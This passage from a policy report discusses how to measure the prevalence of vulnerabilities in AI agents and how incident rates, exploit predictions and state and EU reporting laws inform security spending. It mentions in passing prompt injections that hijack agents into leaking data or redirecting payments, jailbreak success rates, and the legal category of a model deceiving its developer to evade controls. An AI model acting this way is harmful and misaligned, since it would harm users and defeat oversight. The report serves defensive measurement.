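Online platforms already publish a rate based on random samples of use. YouTube estimates its "Violative View Rate", the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company samples views, sends the videos to reviewers, and calculates the rate from their decisions. The rate excludes spam. In *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, YouTube announced that it would update the figure every quarter.

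Sampling views instead of videos gives popular videos more weight, so a banned video with ten million views is ten million times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single view. The random sample also avoids a problem with counts of removed videos, which rise when moderators work harder, much as vulnerability counts rise when people search harder.

AI developers could similarly draw a random sample of sessions from their own services each quarter and have reviewers look for hidden instructions that an agent obeyed. Measuring a rate of about 0.2% to within 0.05 percentage points would require reviewing roughly 31,000 sessions. If successful attacks are much rarer than that, a developer could flag suspicious sessions automatically, review a large share of those, and review a small random sample of the rest to measure what the flags miss.

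Reviewing sessions is also harder than reviewing videos. A reviewer can usually see whether a video breaks a rule, but a hijacked agent may send data to a stranger in a step that looks routine. Reviewers would need the agent's full record of actions, including the documents it read, which raises a privacy problem that public videos don't.

Google paid the statistician Arnold Barnett to review its metric. He called the method "thoroughly sensible", according to Analysis Group's *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021). Barnett read company documents and interviewed Google's data scientists. The full review, Analysis Group's *YouTube’s VVR Methodology*, says he worked from detailed descriptions of the sampling and calculations rather than the programs that carry them out. His review is therefore a reasonable check on the design but a weak one on whether the company followed it. A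 regulator that wanted to rely on such a rate for AI agents should be able to inspect the programs and have its own reviewers judge some of the sampled sessions again.

### Current guidance on AI evaluations

Official guidance on measuring AI is growing quickly, but little of it concerns the prevalence of vulnerabilities. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, limited to automated benchmarks, on how to choose and run them and how to analyse and report the results.

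In July 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, issued joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). Under the guidance, evaluators should define in advance exactly what they want to measure, state what they have left out, and check that they have enough test items. Where software grades the answers, they should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. These steps would also improve vulnerability studies, but the guidance expressly excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results.

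Other recent drafts cover neighbouring subjects. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building a set of tests around an organisation's own objectives. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, including agents, and asked for comments by 18 December. Shared definitions would make it easier to combine surveys, because two teams could at least agree on what to call an attack. Later that month came a draft on evaluating how much AI increases what people can do, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, NIST's new term for advanced AI.)

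None of these documents is a guide to sampling deployed systems. The best models for this are official business surveys, because the agencies that run them already have registers, weights and experience with refusals.

### Cost, legal access and secrecy

The attacks would be cheap, because the study needs at most 38,500 messages and software could send most of them. Staff time would be the main expense. If recruiting, setting up and testing each agent takes three working days, 385 agents take 1,155 days, or about five years of one person's work. A government could afford that, but a security company has little reason to pay for it when scanning its own customers costs almost nothing extra and gets the same headlines.

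A smaller study of 100 randomly sampled agents would cost roughly a quarter as much and still answer the most important question about the 73% figure, which is whether the true rate is near 73% or much lower. Its margin of error would be about ten percentage points, which is enough to tell a rate of 73% from one of 20%.

Legal access is harder to obtain. In many countries, attacking a computer system without permission is a crime, even for a researcher who does no damage. The business's consent may not be enough, because the agent's supplier and the model's developer may also forbid test attacks in their terms. A government could pass a law that protects approved testers, or give a regulator the power to require participation. Requiring participation would largely prevent refusals, but it would give businesses more reason to prepare for the test or hide an agent, and small businesses would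 bear a cost for the sake of a national statistic.

Secrecy protects participants, and promising it will persuade more of them to take part. The researchers should tell owners at once if their agents leak data, and publish only totals. They should also avoid reporting totals for very small groups, since saying that one of the country's two airport agents leaked data would nearly identify it. They can publish the method, the number of messages and the success criterion from the start, but should withhold the exact wording of successful attacks until owners have had time to respond.

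Too much secrecy would make the study as hard to check as the 73% figure. An independent statistician should have access to the full results, including the identities of the agents. The next year's survey also needs a new random sample. Owners who learned about a leak will probably have fixed it, so retesting the same agents would show an improvement that hadn't happened in the rest of the country.

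### A reporting checklist

A publisher of a vulnerability rate should be able to fill in these ten lines, most of them in a sentence:

1. **Target quantity:** the share of what, with which vulnerability, in which place.
2. **Unit:** what counts as one system, and how the study treats products from the same supplier.
3. **Frame:** the list the sample came from, and the systems missing from it.
4. **Selection:** random, with the chance of selection, or else how someone chose the cases.
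5. **Participation:** how many the researchers selected, how many refused, and the rate if all or none of the refusers were vulnerable.
6. **Test:** the attacker's knowledge and tools, the attempt budget and the success criterion.
7. **Errors:** the test's sensitivity and false positive rate, and where the researchers measured them.
8. **Result:** the numerator and denominator as whole numbers, such as 77 of 385, with a 95% interval that allows for weights and shared models.
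9. **Date:** when the tests took place, and what changed since any earlier survey.
10. **Interests:** who paid, who could stop publication, and who outside the team has seen the data.

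## Using vulnerability rates in policy and in allocating effort

A vulnerability rate can meet every item on that checklist and still not show which vulnerability to fix first, because a rare vulnerability can do much more damage than a common one.

### From prevalence to expected loss

The expected loss from a vulnerability is the average amount it costs per year:

expected loss = number of affected systems × chance of a successful attack × harm per attack

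Suppose a city government runs 1,000 AI agents. One flaw lets strangers read an agent's internal notes, and another lets them redirect its payments.

| | Notes flaw | Payments flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Affected agents | 700 (70%) | 50 (5%) |
| Chance of a successful attack on each, per year | 1% | 20% |
| Harm per attack | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $70,000 | $5,000,000 |

The notes flaw is 14 times as common, but the payments flaw costs about 71 times as much.

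All six inputs are estimates, so the city should ask which of them could be wrong enough to change the ranking. The next table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, to make the two losses equal.

| Input | Notes flaw | Payments flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | impossible, since even 100% gives only $100,000 | 0.07%, less than one agent |
| Chance of a successful attack | 71% | 0.28% |
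| Harm per attack | about $714,000 | $7,000 |

No plausible error in either prevalence figure would change the ranking, so a better prevalence survey would be a waste of money for this purpose. The chance of a successful attack deserves more attention, because hardly anyone publishes it and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large for one flaw wouldn't change the ranking, but errors for both could. If the true chances are 10% for the notes flaw and 2% for the payments flaw, the expected losses are $700,000 and $500,000, and the ranking reverses.

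### What the repair costs

The city should spend its money where each dollar prevents the most loss, and that may not be on the flaw that causes the largest loss. Suppose an update from the supplier removes the notes flaw from every agent for $2,000 in total. The update would prevent $70,000 of losses a year, or $35 for each dollar spent.

The payments flaw is harder to repair. Nobody knows which 50 agents have it, so the city has to test all 1,000 at $500 each. It then has to rebuild the payment function of each vulnerable agent at $50,000 per agent, which prevents 80% of the loss. Testing and rebuilding together cost $3 million and prevent $4 million in losses in the first year, or $1.33 per dollar spent. The city should install the cheap update first and then repair the payments flaw, because that repair also saves more than it costs.

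Prevalence matters for this second decision. Each vulnerable agent the city finds and rebuilds saves a net $30,000 in the first year, but testing all the agents costs $500,000 however many are vulnerable. The programme pays for itself within a year only if at least 17 agents, or 1.7%, have the flaw. At a prevalence of 1%, the city would lose $200,000 in that year. It could first test a random 200 agents for $100,000. It would expect to find about ten vulnerable agents if the prevalence is 5% and two if it is 1%, a difference that would usually be large enough to decide.

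### Severity scores and predictions of attack

Companies rarely know how likely each of their flaws is to be attacked, so many repair the ones with the highest severity scores first. Geer and Roytman called this practice "nuts, ineffective, deeply diseconomic, and knee jerk". In their data, even flaws with the top score had only a 3.5% chance of an observed breach, and a higher score didn't always mean a higher chance. The chance was 1.22% for flaws that scored 5 and 0.07% for flaws that scored 7.

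Published attack code was a better sign. Among flaws that appeared in public collections of such code, the share with an observed breach reached 28%. The comparison may somewhat overstate this method's advantage, because Geer and Roytman found breaches by searching logs for known attack signatures, and security companies are probably more likely to write a signature for an attack whose code is public.

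The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) develops the same idea with a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to use each CVE in the next 30 days. *Introducing EPSS v4*, published by Empirical Security, which maintains the model, compares it with the rule "repair everything with a severity score of 7 or higher". That rule covers about 75% of the vulnerabilities that attackers went on to use, but it requires repairing about 121,000 of roughly 239,000 CVEs (50.7%), and only about 6% of those repairs address a flaw with recorded exploitation. EPSS achieves about the same coverage with about 14,000 repairs (6% of the CVEs), and 47% of those repairs address a flaw with recorded exploitation.

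According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the version released in June 2026 is better still. It scored 0.633 on a measure of how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, while the old version scored 0.514 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The company sells support for EPSS, but the advantage over severity scores is too large for a modest bias to remove.

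The new version is also better calibrated, so among flaws with a predicted 10% chance of exploitation, closer to 10% should be exploited. This matters because the expected-loss formula requires a probability, and a ranking isn't enough. But an EPSS score is the chance that somebody, somewhere, will exploit the flaw. The chance that attackers will succeed against a particular company is usually much lower.

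EPSS scores only flaws that have a CVE number, which prompt injection and jailbreak weaknesses often lack. To decide which of those weaknesses to fix first, a company needs its own records of attempted attacks.

### Lists of exploited vulnerabilities

A list of known exploited vulnerabilities is simpler to use than a prediction. A company that runs a product with a listed flaw should install the fix. But a flaw is added to the list only after attackers have used it. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that for 23.43% of the vulnerabilities VulnCheck listed between January and June 2026, attacks had begun by the day the CVE was published. A patching deadline counted from CVE publication could not have prevented those first attacks.

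The same article describes exploitation as faster than ever, because the median time from a CVE's publication to its inclusion as a known exploited vulnerability fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But the share exploited by publication day also fell, from 28.93%. The number of new CVEs may explain part of the shorter median. A list compiled in June can't include flaws published that spring that will take a year to be added, so a surge in new flaws lowers the median even if attackers work at the same speed. A government considering shorter patching deadlines should group flaws by month of publication, follow each group for the same length of time, and compare how quickly attackers exploit them.

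### A statistic against patching deadlines

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of research for policymakers, argues against a law that would make companies patch all vulnerabilities within a fixed number of days, because companies would waste resources, "given that 95 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities are never exploited". The figure comes from a 2021 study.

"Never" is too strong, because a 2021 study can only count vulnerabilities with no recorded exploitation by then. The 95% may also be out of date. Empirical Security counted about 12,000 vulnerabilities with exploitation activity every month in early 2025, or 5% of the 239,000 it compared. If 5% see activity in a single month, the share that ever does is probably higher. The two figures may use different definitions of exploitation, though, and attempted attacks are easier to find than successful ones.

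Even if 95% of flaws are never exploited, patching all of them can still save money. Suppose a company has 400 flaws, each of which costs $300 to patch. Attackers exploit 20 of them (5%) somewhere in the world, and each of those 20 has a one in ten chance of costing this company $100,000. Patching all 400 costs $120,000 and prevents an expected $200,000 of losses, so it is worthwhile even though 380 of the patches were unnecessary.

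The argument becomes much stronger if the company can predict which flaws attackers will use. With the coverage and efficiency reported for EPSS, it could patch 32 flaws for $9,600, including 15 of the 20 that attackers will use, and prevent $150,000 of losses. The other 368 patches would cost $110,400 and prevent only $50,000 of losses, so a law that required them would waste money in this example.

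The argument depends on prediction, so it is weaker for AI agents, where most prompt injections have neither a CVE number nor an EPSS score. NIST's April 2026 decision to no longer enrich every CVE entry is better supported because it required only a count of submissions.

### Which controls reduce incidents

A vulnerability rate doesn't show which protective measures work. To find that out, researchers have to compare incidents at organisations with and without each measure. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* collected 18 studies that did this, 11 from industry and seven from universities. The most effective measure was reducing the attack surface (the parts of a system that outsiders can reach), for example by closing unused network connections. The second most effective was installing security updates quickly.

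The results for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, look contradictory. A Microsoft study found that it made accounts 99% less likely to be compromised. The insurance broker Marsh tested 11 measures by comparing organisations rather than accounts, and multi-factor authentication came last. Organisations that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim, while those that used multi-factor authentication were only 1.44 times less likely.

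Both results could be right, because one measures risk per account and the other measures risk per organisation. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 accounts, each with a 1% chance of being broken into during the year. At least one will almost certainly be broken into. The organisation then requires a second proof of identity on 900 accounts, but not on 100 old ones, and this cuts the risk to each of the 900 by 99%. The chance of at least one break-in is still about 67%, so the organisation's risk has fallen by a factor of only 1.5. The review likewise suggests that inconsistent use explains some of the gap, though Marsh's clients may also face more skilled attackers.

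The same could happen to a company that puts a strong prompt injection filter on 90% of its agents. If the unfiltered agents can reach the same data, an attacker can use one of those.

None of the 18 studies gives conclusive evidence that a measure caused the improvement. In one, organisations with multi-factor authentication paid 69% of ransom demands, compared with 81% for those without it. A second login step has no obvious effect on whether a company can recover from ransomware, so the difference is probably partly because organisations that use it are better run in other ways. These studies concern ordinary computer systems, not AI agents. It seems reasonable to expect that fewer permissions and fewer connected tools would make AI agents safer too, but someone would have to measure that.

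### How much evidence a decision needs

A decision needs strong evidence if a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse. Many security decisions carry neither risk, so a company can make them without knowing how common the relevant vulnerabilities are.

| Decision | Evidence that is usually enough |
|---|---|
| Limit what an agent may do | one confirmed break of a similar agent |
| Repair a flaw in one's own product | a successful attack on that product |
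| Hire people to review reports | a count of reports |
| Choose between two vendors | success rates from the same attacks, attempt budget and judge |
| Set a legal limit | a standard test with known error rates and a large enough sample |
| Decide whether security is improving | prevalence from two random samples, tested in the same way |

Suppose an agent pays 2,000 invoices a year, 100 of them above $5,000, and researchers have hijacked a similar agent. The company could require a person to approve the 100 large payments. At six minutes each and $60 an hour, this would cost $600 a year. If a hijacked payment would cost $30,000, the rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of one is above 2% and the reviewer would catch it. One hijacking by researchers doesn't prove that the chance is that high, but the company risks only $600 if it is wrong, and it can drop the rule next year.

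Choosing between vendors requires knowing which one's systems are weaker, since both may have had breaks. A common test measures this better than incident counts do. In one study covered by the review, the number of internet addresses and domains that web hosting companies managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Ranking those companies by number of incidents would therefore have mostly ranked them by size.

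A legal limit also has to separate good systems from bad ones reliably. Suppose the law allows an agent to fail at most 5% of a standard set of attacks, and an inspector draws 100 attacks at random. An agent with a true failure rate of 4% would fail six or more, and be banned, 21% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 8% would pass 18% of the time. Drawing more attacks would reduce both errors, but the result would still depend on which attacks are in the set. Claude Opus 5 would have passed a 5% limit against Gray Swan's older automated attacker and failed it badly against the stronger one. A regulator would have to update the attacks regularly, and each update would make the limit stricter or looser even if its text stayed the same.

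### Severe harms without a track record

The expected-loss formula works best for attacks that happen often enough for their rate to be measured. Suppose a certain kind of AI failure would cost $10 billion and hasn't happened in ten years. If the yearly chance is constant, it could be as high as 26%, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in ten years. Ten years without a failure is therefore consistent with an expected loss anywhere from almost nothing to $2.6 billion a year.

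Even this range is reliable only if next year resembles the last ten. Agents that could only draft emails five years ago may now send money, and attackers have better tools. A longer record doesn't help much if most of it comes from systems that nobody uses any more.

Analysts can instead break the harm into steps and test each one. For an agent that controls equipment at a power station, they could estimate how often a hidden instruction gets through, how often the agent obeys it and how often an independent safety system fails to stop the agent. But multiplying these rates can understate the risk if the safeguards share a weakness, which testing each one separately wouldn't reveal. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time, independently, all three fail together one time in a million. If one stolen administrator password disables all three, and attackers have such a password in one case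 in a thousand, all three fail together about a thousand times as often.

A certain loss of $1 million and a one in a thousand chance of losing $1 billion also have the same expected loss. A company with $50 million in the bank would survive losing $1 million but not $1 billion. Governments have a similar reason to spend more on preventing a disaster than its expected loss alone would justify, especially if it could kill many people.

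Lawmakers have acted on severe risks without a vulnerability rate. The opening findings of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) cite concern that advanced AI systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", but give no figure for how common any weakness is. Acting without such a figure is defensible for a law that mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, because these duties cost far less than the disasters they concern.

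### Incident reports under state law

New official data will come from SB 53 and two similar state laws, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three cover developers of "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

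| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First yearly summary of incidents | from January 2027 | from January 2028 | by January 2029 |
| Official list of large developers | no | from January 2027 | from January 2027 |
| Independent audits | no | no | from January 2028 |

The three laws share a narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, if the result is death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. A prompt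 injection that leaked a million customers' records would normally fit none of these categories, so the official count will be almost no help in estimating how common ordinary vulnerabilities are.

None of the laws requires developers to report how much people use their models. New York and Illinois will know how many large developers there are, because each developer must file a statement identifying itself and its owners. But a rate of incidents per developer would be nearly useless when one developer serves a billion people and another serves a few hundred companies.

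The yearly summaries will also be hard to combine. A developer that operates in all three states may have to report the same incident three times, and because the summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, someone who added them up could count it as three incidents. Each summary covers the incidents officials have *reviewed* since the last one, so a backlog could move incidents from one year to the next and create a false trend. Outside researchers can't correct either problem because the individual reports are exempt from public records laws.

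New York could fix part of this without a new law. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the state's new AI office can impose additional reporting requirements. It could ask every developer for quarterly counts of sessions and agent actions, and for the date of each incident. It could also agree with the other two states on a shared number for each incident.

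### What the Illinois audits will measure

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

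Unlike most AI security statistics, the audits will cover the whole group they describe, because the law requires every large developer within its scope to undergo one. If eight of ten developers pass, the pass rate for the group is 80%, with no sampling error and no developers declining to take part. But this rate will measure compliance, because the auditor has to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties to write, follow and publish a safety framework and to release reports on its models. A developer could follow its framework perfectly and still have a model that anyone can jailbreak.

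Different auditors may also interpret "substantially" differently, so differences between developers' results will partly reflect differences between their auditors. Audit reports must describe the methods used and any material deviations from the rules, and developers must publish the reports with redactions. These descriptions will probably be more useful than the number of passes.

### Reports under European law

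The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report every vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The rules for the products themselves follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

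Manufacturers submit each report only once, through a platform described in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This should prevent the triple counting that could happen in the United States.

The reports alone still won't show what share of known flaws attackers use because, as TechTarget notes, they exclude routine bugs and vulnerabilities that manufacturers patched before anyone exploited them. ENISA could estimate that share by matching the reports to a list of all the flaws published for the same products. To calculate prevalence, it would also need to know how many installations there are and how many have the fix.

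The first yearly comparison is likely to mislead people because the duty applied for only 112 days of 2026. If manufacturers send ten reports a day throughout, the totals will be 1,120 for 2026 and 3,650 for 2027, an increase of 226% with no change in the number of attacks per day. The actual number of reports may also rise for a while because more manufacturers learn about the duty.

The EU's AI Act could supply something closer to a sampling frame. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems and to enter many of those systems in an EU database. High-risk systems include those that employers use to assess job applicants and those that banks use to assess borrowers. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.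 The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

Once the database is full, a regulator could draw a random sample from it and test the systems for vulnerabilities. The result would represent only registered systems, which exclude most customer-service agents. One entry for a recruitment tool could also represent thousands of employers, each with its own settings and applicant records. The regulator would therefore need a list of the employers using each sampled tool before it could estimate how many have a vulnerable one.
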